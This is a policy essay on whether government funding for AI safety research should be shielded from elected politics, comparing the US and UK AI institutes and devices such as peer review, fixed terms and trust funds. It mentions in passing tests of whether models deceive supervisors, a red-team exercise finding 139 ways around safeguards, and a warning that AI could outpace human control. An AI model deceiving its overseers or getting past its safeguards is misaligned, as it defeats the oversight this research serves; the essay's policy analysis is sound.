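# Should Government Funding for AI Safety Research Be Insulated from Elected Politics?

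## What insulation would mean, and how two AI institutes are run today

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it involves testing models, often before their developers release them, to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether they would deceive the people supervising them. Most of the rest is aimed at making AI systems do what people intend. AI companies do a good deal of this work, and governments pay for some of it. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each founded a public institute to do such research.

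Elected politicians control public funding for AI safety research. They can increase it, redirect it to different problems, withhold the findings or close the programme. Some people want to take away part of this control because they think the research needs years of steady work, which politics rarely allows. Others answer that voters should keep control over how the state spends money against a danger whose size experts still dispute. Insulation is any rule or arrangement that stops elected politicians from taking or reversing a particular decision at will. "Insulate the funding" can therefore mean several different things, depending on which decisions the rule or arrangement covers.

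### What governments pay for, and by which route

Politicians can change what counts as AI safety research. In the British institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers defined AI safety broadly, as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. These included psychological, social and economic harms as well as physical ones, so the programme covered tests for biased or discriminatory outputs and tests for help with weapons. Ministers defined AI security separately, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal from them. A later minister who prefers "security" to "safety", or who reads "serious harm" narrowly, can end a line of research without changing the budget.

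Public money reaches researchers by three main routes. A government can employ them directly in an in-house institute, as both countries do. The British department justified this by arguing that tests touching national security need access to very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have. Such an institute mainly produces evaluations, which are systematic assessments of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. These evaluations are advisory, and the British paper ruled out any role for the institute in deciding whether a company may release a model.

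A government can also give grants, for which outside scientists propose projects and an agency chooses among them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) works this way, and its *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of AI research. (The title follows a presidential order of September 2026 telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, has also funded work this way, awarding $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on testing and evaluating AI.

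The remaining route is a contract or similar agreement, under which an outside organisation runs a programme the agency has designed. NIST made one with MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government, to run AI centres. NIST's acting director described the aim as removing barriers to American AI innovation, which is very different from safety research. Work done under a contract follows the customer's priorities, which can change from year to year.

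The funding route affects how much control politicians have over the research. An in-house researcher is a government employee, so a minister can direct their work through the ordinary chain of command. A university group with a three-year grant is more independent, at least until the grant runs out.

### Four decisions inside "the funding"

Politicians who fund this research take four decisions, and insulation would change each of them in a different way:

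- **How much money there is.** Legislators usually settle this every year. Insulating it would mean guaranteeing a sum, or a floor under it, for several years, so that a later government could not cut it simply by writing a smaller number into the next budget. Politicians could still choose the subject.
- **Which problems the money goes to.** Insulating this would hand the research agenda to scientists or to a board. A minister could not order the institute to drop work on biased outputs, or to take up work on Chinese models.
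- **Who receives it.** For grants, insulation would mean that a panel of experts picks the winners and no minister can add or strike a name. An in-house institute has no applicants, and the nearest equivalent is the choice of its director and senior staff. Insulation there would protect a director from dismissal without stated cause.
- **What may be published.** Insulating this would let researchers release findings without political clearance, or oblige them to release findings on a fixed timetable. It raises a difficulty that the budget does not, since a detailed account of how a model helps an attacker is useful to attackers.

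A body's funding and its findings can be protected separately. A minister might have to approve every report from a body with a guaranteed budget, while a body that is free to publish what it likes might be at risk of closure every year.

An arm's-length body is a publicly funded organisation that ministers do not direct day to day. A body has statutory footing if an act of the legislature set it up, so the executive cannot abolish it by decision alone. A body can have one of these features without the other. One with statutory footing can still take daily instructions from a minister, and a minister who creates an arm's-length body without legislation can usually dissolve it the same way.

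People who favour insulation tend to worry about volatility, meaning large changes in funding, mission or leadership after a change in who governs. They attribute some of it to a commitment problem. A government may make a promise in good faith, but researchers and companies do not believe it because that government or its successor may later gain by breaking it. Opponents worry about entrenchment, meaning that one group's priorities are so well protected that outsiders cannot change them even when those priorities are wrong.

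### The United States: steady money, and little else steady

The American body has had three names. The Biden administration created it inside NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, following a presidential executive order on AI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its original tasks as assessing AI risks, publishing safety benchmarks and convening a consortium of outside organisations. President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office in January 2025, but the institute continued. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

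The centre's annual funding stayed the same through a change of president and a change of mission. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 resources to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Few people in Washington defend this level of funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre could use more, and a bipartisan bill would double it.

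When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new mission emphasised American competitiveness, studying foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses, and resisting regulation by other governments. By March 2026, when NIST (2026) presented the centre's work to an advisory committee, two of the centre's five focus areas concerned the spread of American AI at home and abroad, and a third concerned competition with China. The other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the centre's earlier testing agreements with AI companies had been renegotiated to bring them into line with the Commerce Secretary's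 directives.

It is less clear how much the daily work changed. The centre's remit still includes evaluating models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to put the centre into law, said at a hearing covered by MeriTalk that the old and new versions had "many of the same functions". Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that it was testing frontier models and doing research as it always had. The 2025 renaming changed priorities and public language but probably left much of the laboratory work in place.

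The 2026 renaming seems to have changed only words. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described the presidential order behind it, which required the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" as far as the law allows. NIST acted quickly. It last revised its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are close to those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

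In April 2026 the Commerce Department gave the centre a new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The White House removed him four days later. Press accounts differ a little on how. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that he was abruptly asked to resign, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned about three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported in August. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then became acting director while keeping that job. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

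**Publication.** The evidence on this decision is the most mixed. In autumn 2025, political control was compatible with publication. The centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, found the Chinese models weaker and easier to hijack, and released the results. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick welcomed the finding as proof that "American AI dominates". The president's AI plan had asked for this kind of study.

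In May 2026, the White House had the centre take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop issuing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed people quoted in the Hindustan Times story. In August, members of Congress began asking about the silence. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

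That last description goes too far, because NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, after the order to stop. A list of NIST updates also includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, issued under the centre's newest name. The celebrated assessment of 2025 also concerned a Chinese model. One assessment since the order is thin evidence, but it fits a pattern in which the administration releases findings about foreign systems and withholds findings about American ones. A partial stop of that kind could mislead readers more than a complete one, because the public record would show only the weaknesses of competitors.

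Reluctance to publish predates this administration. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise that NIST ran with a partner company, and they found 139 new ways around the safeguards. NIST never released the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that several people told *Wired* the agency held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and that a former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been very difficult under Biden as well. If that account is right, officials needed no order to withhold the report, because they guessed that the next politicians would dislike it. A rule against ministers blocking reports would not have helped much in that case, but a fixed publication date might have.

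**Who gives the instructions.** Around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly with him, according to the news site The Information. It also reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information cited one White House official and one Commerce Department official, both unnamed. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carries Reuters' summary of the report. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, added that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

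These reports are consistent and come from people in different positions, so their general direction is fairly reliable, but the details are less certain. An informal reporting line leaves few documents, and no account so far shows a White House official changing the result of a particular test. Critics told the Associated Press they feared this would happen, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and standing.

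The Associated Press also calls the centre "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but this is not a legal description, because no statute establishes the centre. Congress funds it without having defined its purpose, which Obernolte's bill would do. In the meantime, a Commerce Secretary could rename the centre and rewrite its mission by announcement, and the White House could remove its director within a week, without breaking any rule that the press accounts mention. A charter in law or a protected term for the director might have made either step harder.

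### Britain: more money, a narrower remit and a new department

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The founding policy paper called it "a new institution established for the long-term" and said the government would continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute continued to show a need for that level of public money. A policy paper does not bind the next government, and the Conservatives lost office in July 2024.

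The new Labour government kept the institute but narrowed its work. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and announced a team on criminal misuse of AI, including for chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said that the work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test, and Sunak had promised to look at everything from social harms to the most extreme risks, so the work did change for people studying those topics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, objected that it was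 unclear whether anyone in government would now take them up.

Britain dropped "safety" from the name about four months before the United States did. The two governments came from opposite sides of politics.

In 2024 the Labour government also planned to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, but nothing in the government's later documents suggests that it did so. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, on his first day as prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The same document describes a new agency for government recruitment, pensions and similar services as operating "at arm's length", but does not use that phrase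 for the institute. The institute is therefore in the Cabinet Office at the end of 2026, although its own website still placed it in the abolished department as late as 30 November.

The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but it had drawbacks. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its founding, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of the department "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. An arm's-length body with its own legal existence would probably have stayed where it was and been given a new sponsoring minister.

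**The people.** Britain's institute has also had considerable turnover at the top, but no one has reported a dismissal on political grounds. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, led the institute. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) included warm tributes from Burnham and his AI minister. While she held both posts, Leung helped run the body that produces the evidence and advised the politician who uses it, and that closeness seems to have served the institute well.

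Press accounts usually give the British budget as a multiple of the American one, and the multiples differ almost entirely because they start from different American figures. The Associated Press wrote that the US centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets a year, which makes the British figure about $80 million. Transformer wrote "almost six times", but it counted the American loan and so started from about $15 million, which gives a little under $90 million. Both point to a British budget of roughly £60 million to £67 million a year at 2026 exchange rates, for a staff more than three times as large as the American one.

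On 24 October 2026, four days before its annual budget, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, along with £100 million for a separate laboratory to detect biological threats. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* did not give the number of years over which the institute will receive the money, so the yearly increase could be moderate or large. The addition is about $160 million, or 16 years of the American centre's regular appropriation.

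**Publication.** On 29 November 2026 the two directors wrote to the prime minister, warning that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read out this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he used the letter to argue for an agreement among the G20 countries, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027.

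The prime minister's office published the letter on the government website on 30 November (AI Security Institute, 2026), and the institute posted it the same day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). This was strikingly open for such an alarming opinion, but it is weak evidence of independence because Burnham wanted the letter out. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as one about the safety of a system a ministry had just bought, but no such case has come to light.

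### No legal protection on either side, and very different results

The two institutes have had similar treatment. Both began in the same month under governments that have since lost power. In the first half of 2025, both had "safety" removed from their names and shifted towards crime, national security or foreign threats. In 2026 both moved closer to the head of government, the British institute through a public transfer to the Cabinet Office and the American one through an informal arrangement that the press uncovered. Neither is known to have had legal protection against these changes.

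The British institute has a growing budget, which the prime minister quotes to Parliament, while the American centre has an acting director and a restriction on what it may publish. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. When the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, it seems to have paid little attention to its own testing centre's evaluations.

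Legal protection cannot explain this gap, because neither institute had it, but several other differences could. The two heads of government see the subject differently. The British institute is larger, which alone makes it more useful to a politician looking for expert backing. The American centre also has a more awkward task, since it examines companies that its own government regards as national champions or, in Anthropic's case, has been quarrelling with. Two countries are too few to separate these explanations, and three years is a short time in which to tell a protected institute from one that has had a run of friendly ministers.

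Guaranteeing the American centre's existing budget would have changed nothing important between 2024 and 2026, since it received $10 million every year anyway. The damage, if one sees it that way, came through the choice of director, the order on publication and the mission, so insulation would have had to cover those. Much of it happened within a single presidency. Trump was in office when Burns became director and when he lost the job, and the centre was free to publish in 2025 but restricted in 2026. If volatility means change that follows a change of government, it covers the renaming in 2025 but not most of what happened afterwards.

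## Ways to insulate research money, and how well each has held

Legislators commonly insulate public bodies with five devices, developed for science agencies, regulators and central banks: expert peer review of awards, fixed terms and protection from dismissal for leaders, a basis in statute, funding from outside the annual budget, and arm's-length status. Each protects only some of the four decisions. American politicians put pressure on nearly all of these devices in 2025 and 2026, which made the weaknesses of each easier to see.

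### Expert peer review of awards

In peer review, scientists who know a field score the proposals sent to a funding agency, and officials use the scores to choose the winners. This protects the choice of recipients from ministers and their appointees, who might otherwise reward friends or reject projects they dislike. It does not protect the size of the budget, and agency officials still choose which subjects to invite proposals on.

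In the United States this protection rested largely on custom. Officials usually had the legal power to depart from the reviewers' advice, but they mostly followed it. In August 2025 President Trump told them to stop deferring in an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). The order instructs every agency head to name a senior appointee who will review grants before the agency issues them. Appointees must use their "independent judgment", and peer review may continue provided that its recommendations "remain advisory". Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". The order does not require appointees to explain publicly why they passed over a highly rated proposal.

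In the order, Trump justified the change by complaining of National Science Foundation grants for ideological causes, results that other scientists cannot reproduce, and an application process that favours institutions able to hire expert help. One of his complaints was that the foundation "gave millions to develop AI-powered social media censorship tools". Some researchers would describe work on AI and misinformation as AI safety research, at least on the broad definition that Britain adopted in 2023. An appointee could now refuse such a project even if a panel of computer scientists ranked it first.

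The order also applies to grants already running. Appointees must review awards every year, and agencies must include a clause allowing "termination for convenience", a government purchasing term for ending an agreement even when the recipient has done nothing wrong. A three-year grant used to give a university group roughly three years of independence, but with this clause it gives much less. The order treats cooperative agreements as grants, so an agency cannot avoid the review by using one instead.

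An executive order binds agencies, but the administration also wanted the new terms in regulation. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, and about 40 agencies proposed a rule. The existing government-wide text is guidance that each agency adopts separately, according to the National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). The rule would make it binding regulation, and OMB could then change the terms for every agency on a single date. Recipients could no longer appeal a discretionary termination within the agency and could only challenge it in court. Mondaq's *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (2026) says the clause probably responds to court decisions that blocked earlier terminations, and that it could discourage recipients from investing in long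 projects.

The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and Senate Democrats argued that OMB had no authority to make it. Congress then barred OMB from completing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026, in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) gives the votes as 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, so many Republicans voted for a bill that held up their own president's rule. Because the bill also kept the government open, the margin is a poor measure of how much they cared about peer review.

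At the start of December, the freeze was days from expiring. OMB had asked Congress for another stopgap, lasting until 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). None of the pending funding bills included an extension of the freeze, according to a campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House spending committee, insists any final deal must block the rule. She would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026).

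The freeze also covers only the rule, so the 2025 order remains in place and agencies can apply it through their own procedures. A president weakened peer review by signing one order, while Congress needed large majorities to delay the next step by a hundred days. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues for a permanent block. That would still leave appointees with the powers they hold under the order, unless Congress also wrote into law how much weight peer review carries.

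### Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

A fixed term sets how long a leader may serve. A for-cause rule lets a president or minister dismiss that leader only for certain reasons, usually neglect or misconduct. A term without a for-cause rule protects very little. On 1 August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a year and a half into her four-year term and hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

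Protecting a leader from dismissal indirectly protects other decisions, because a director who is hard to fire can continue an unpopular line of research or release an awkward report. This protection works against a president or minister but not against a legislature that cuts the budget.

For ninety years Congress could give this protection to the heads of some American agencies. The Supreme Court had allowed it in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. FTC commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

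In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. It held that letting presidents remove FTC commissioners only for cause violated the separation of powers, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who enforce the law use that power on his behalf, so he must be able to remove them. Voters can then hold him responsible for what they do. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it designed agencies insulated from the president, but the majority treated that insulation as the fault in the design. It added that officials who escape presidential oversight often just become more subservient to Congress.

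The ruling leaves several kinds of protection standing, or at least undecided:

- **The Federal Reserve.** On the same day the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the central bank. Five justices to four left in place an order that keeps her in office while the case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads *Cook* as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the decision narrow and stresses that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Chief Justice Roberts left open whether Trump could eventually show cause.
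- **Bodies without executive power.** The majority declined to define executive power fully and noted that not every office Congress creates has any. They contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A board that only investigates and reports might therefore keep its protection, but the Court did not decide that question.
- **Lower officials.** The Court did not settle whether Congress can still protect officials whom a department head appoints, or what happens to the job protections of ordinary civil servants. The three dissenting justices predicted chaos in the lower courts.

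It is a close question whether the president could dismiss the members of an AI testing body at will. The Commerce Department's centre tests models by agreement with their developers, and it issues no binding rules and sues no one. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and voluntary testing does not obviously fit that description. Congress could therefore argue that it may protect members of a separate board from such dismissal if the board only tests and reports.

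The argument would weaken if Congress gave the board power to block a release or make companies hand over their models. After *Slaughter*, American legislators may have to choose between a safety body with authority over companies and one whose leaders are protected from removal. That protection is also uncertain for a board that awards grants, because a court could regard handing out federal money as carrying out the law.

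As substitutes, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate approval for more posts, a minimum number of members before a board can act, or a supermajority for its decisions. These rules can stop a president from acting through a board on his own, but they can also stop the board from acting at all, which might suit a president who wants no research published.

British law has no equivalent obstacle. Parliament can protect the head of a research institute from dismissal on any terms it chooses, but a later Parliament can repeal the protection by a simple majority.

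### Statutory footing

Establishing a funding body by law helps to protect the choice of which problems it funds, because the law usually also states the body's purpose. This protects against interference by the executive, including a later government without a legislative majority, but not by the legislature.

The Office of Research and Development at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran laboratories and assessed how toxic chemicals were, separately from the offices that wrote regulations. The separation mattered because officials who want or oppose a particular rule have a stake in the scientific findings. But it was poorly protected. Congress had required the agency by law to do environmental research, but the agency's head largely decided how to organise that research.

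In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was eliminating its Office of Research and Development, which had employed roughly 1,500 people. Some scientists moved to the offices that write rules, and the agency put a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions inside the administrator's own office. The EPA presented the change as a way to bring research closer to its legal duties. Its scientific integrity policy forbade managers to suppress findings, but such a policy does not stop an agency from closing the laboratories that produce them. This is the closest American case to an AI institute inside a department, because the scientists were government employees and their independence depended on how the agency was organised.

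A statute would have made the closure harder, though perhaps not impossible. Congress had recognised the US Agency for International Development in a 1998 law, but in early 2025 the administration cancelled most of its programmes. On 1 July the State Department took over the rest, although Congress had not voted to abolish the agency. Staff can sue and sometimes win, but courts take months, and by then many have found other work.

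A charter for the Commerce Department's centre would therefore protect its name and list of tasks better than its work. A law can require the centre to evaluate models for biological risk, but an unwilling head can assign only two people to the job. Detailed duties with deadlines are harder to evade, because anyone can see when an official has missed one.

### Money from outside the annual budget

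Legislators can protect the amount of research money by approving it years in advance or by giving a funding body its own source of income. This mainly protects against cuts in the next annual budget, and so against legislators who want to cut quietly. Three American bodies had versions of this protection, with very different results.

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 as a private non-profit that passed federal money to radio and television stations. From the 1970s Congress approved the money two years ahead, so that politicians who disliked a programme could not immediately punish its makers. In the spring of 2025 Trump ordered the corporation to stop funding NPR and PBS and tried to remove three of its directors. The corporation replied that it was not an agency under his authority and sued over the attempted removals.

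Then Trump asked Congress for a rescission, a law cancelling money that Congress has already approved. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, but a 1974 law lets a rescission proposed by the president pass by a simple majority. In July 2025 the Senate approved this one by 51 to 48 and the House by 216 to 213. It took back about $1.1 billion, the corporation's whole funding for the next two fiscal years. The corporation's board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. Advance funding had given the corporation some ability to resist the president, but it did not protect the money once a bare majority in Congress sided with him.

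Multi-year money is less exposed to "pocket rescissions", an advantage that has become more valuable. In a pocket rescission, a president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress has to answer. This works only on money that is about to expire, so a five-year research budget is exposed to it much less often than an annual one. According to Akin, DeLauro and Patty Murray, her Senate counterpart, both regard the practice as illegal.

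The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, was created by a 2010 law that lets it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a fixed cap, without an annual vote. Lenders challenged this arrangement as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024 by seven votes to two. These protections were in place when Trump returned to office.

In February 2025 Russell Vought, who also runs the Office of Management and Budget, became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not draw its next instalment because it had enough in reserve, and he told staff to stop most of their work. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve by almost half, in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. In November the Justice Department argued that the bureau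 could not lawfully draw money at all while the Federal Reserve was making losses. A federal judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and Vought asked for more money in January 2026.

The 2010 law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau protected its funding from a hostile Congress, but most of the damage came from the bureau's own acting head. The funding is useful only if the director chooses to draw it. The law tried to address this by giving the director a five-year term and allowing removal only for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal in 2020. After that, whoever chose the director effectively controlled the money too. An AI safety institute with a guaranteed income would have the same weakness if the president could replace its director at will.

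The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) has done much better. The 2010 health reform law created it to fund studies that compare medical treatments. Its money comes from a trust fund, which receives set sums from the Treasury and a small annual fee that insurers and employers' health plans pay for each person they cover. It is a non-profit outside the government, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, appoints most of its board, not the president. The law also requires it to release findings within 90 days of receiving them. This resembles the fixed publication date that might have brought out NIST's unpublished 2024 exercise.

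In 2017, Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress and tried to repeal the law that created PCORI. The institute survived, and in December 2019, while Trump was still president, Congress renewed its trust fund for ten years.

PCORI's design probably helped, since no single official could shut it down. Its politics also helped. Opponents had feared that officials would use its research to ration care, so the law forbids PCORI to use a standard measure of cost per year of healthy life to decide which treatments to recommend. In exchange for giving up a question that many health economists consider central, the institute got a long period of stable funding. It is also little known outside medicine, and its studies seldom threaten a national industry. AI safety research may not stay so obscure. The trust fund's present authority ends in 2029, when its supporters will have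 to win another vote.

### Arm's-length status

Arm's-length status mainly protects individual awards and reports from ministers, who still appoint most of the leaders and set the budget.

Two British health bodies show how much protection an organisation gains from being established in law. Public Health England was an executive agency, with its own chief executive and budget but no separate legal existence. In August 2020, in the middle of the pandemic, ministers announced that they would replace it, which did not require an act of Parliament. NHS England, which ran the health service, did have its own legal existence. When Keir Starmer announced its abolition in March 2025, his government expected this to take about two years because Parliament would have to change the law. Within weeks, NHS England had new leaders and plans for deep staff cuts. The statute delayed its formal abolition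 and gave opponents time to object, but did not prevent these changes.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is more strongly protected from ministers than the country's AI Security Institute. It funds ambitious, risky science, including an AI safety programme called Safeguarded AI. The 2022 act that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, after which they may do so by regulation. They also have little power to direct its research.

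The act has two gaps that matter for AI. It doesn't fix ARIA's budget, so a government could keep the agency open but give it very little money. It also lets ministers give ARIA directions in the interests of national security. That exception may matter more for AI than for biology or materials science, because governments increasingly describe AI safety as a national security matter, and Britain renamed its own institute on that basis. A minister who wanted to redirect ARIA's AI work would have a plausible legal argument.

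### Independence in law and independence in practice

These cases come mostly from one country in two unusually turbulent years, so they may make legal protection look weaker than it normally is. Political scientists have also studied whether legally independent regulators behave independently. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, found that regulators with stronger formal protection tended to be more independent in practice. Martino Maggetti's 2007 study of a smaller group of Western European regulators found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

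The two findings are compatible because a tendency across many bodies allows for exceptions in both directions, and the AI institutes and the CFPB are among them. The British institute has no known legal protection and still published an alarming letter, with the prime minister's support. The CFPB had more legal protection than almost any other American agency, and an acting director halted most of its work within days. The law seems to work mainly by making interference more difficult. A minister who is mildly irritated by a report will probably not go through a court case or a new act of Parliament to interfere, while a president who has made the agency a target will accept that kind of difficulty.

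Regulators are also an imperfect guide to research funders. Companies whose business depends on a regulator's decisions may go to court if a minister breaks the rules, but a researcher whose grant has ended has less money for lawyers and may want to apply to the same agency next year.

The Federal Reserve is the usual model for people who want to insulate a public body, partly because of independent central banks' record on inflation. In *The Myth of Independence* (2017), a history of Congress and the Federal Reserve, political scientist Sarah Binder and investment manager Mark Spindel argue that the Fed's independence lasts only while Congress wants it. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve Act and can amend it. After economic crises, legislators have blamed the central bank and then changed the law, often giving it more power while also making it more accountable. They tolerate its independence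 because they need somebody to make painful decisions about interest rates and take the blame afterwards.

*Trump v. Cook* is consistent with this, because the Court protected a Federal Reserve governor from the president by applying a rule that Congress wrote.

If Binder and Spindel are right, the best protection for an AI safety funder would be a legislature that finds it useful. Congress has not yet needed such a funder as it needs a central bank. Interest-rate decisions cannot wait, but politicians can usually postpone a decision about a dangerous model or leave it to the company. This could change after a serious accident, when legislators would want expert evidence and someone else to blame. Until then, even a strong statute would have only a fairly small group of supporters to defend it. Patients' organisations and medical researchers defended PCORI in this way. Public broadcasting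 had a much larger group of supporters, but they still fell short by a handful of votes.

| Device | Decision it mainly protects | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Expert peer review | Who receives the money | A president can make the reviewers' advice optional by executive order |
| Fixed term and for-cause rule | Choice of leaders, and through them the research agenda and publication | In the US, unconstitutional for FTC commissioners and probably for other heads with executive power; a fixed term alone does not prevent dismissal |
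| Statutory footing | Which problems the money goes to, and whether the body exists | An unwilling head can stop the work without repealing the law |
| Money voted in advance | How much there is | A simple majority in Congress can take it back |
| Own source of income or trust fund | How much there is | A director can decline to draw the money; the legislature can lower the cap or let the fund expire |
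| Arm's-length status | Who receives the money and what may be published | Ministers still appoint leaders and set budgets, and without a statute they can close the body |

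## What interrupted funding costs long-term research

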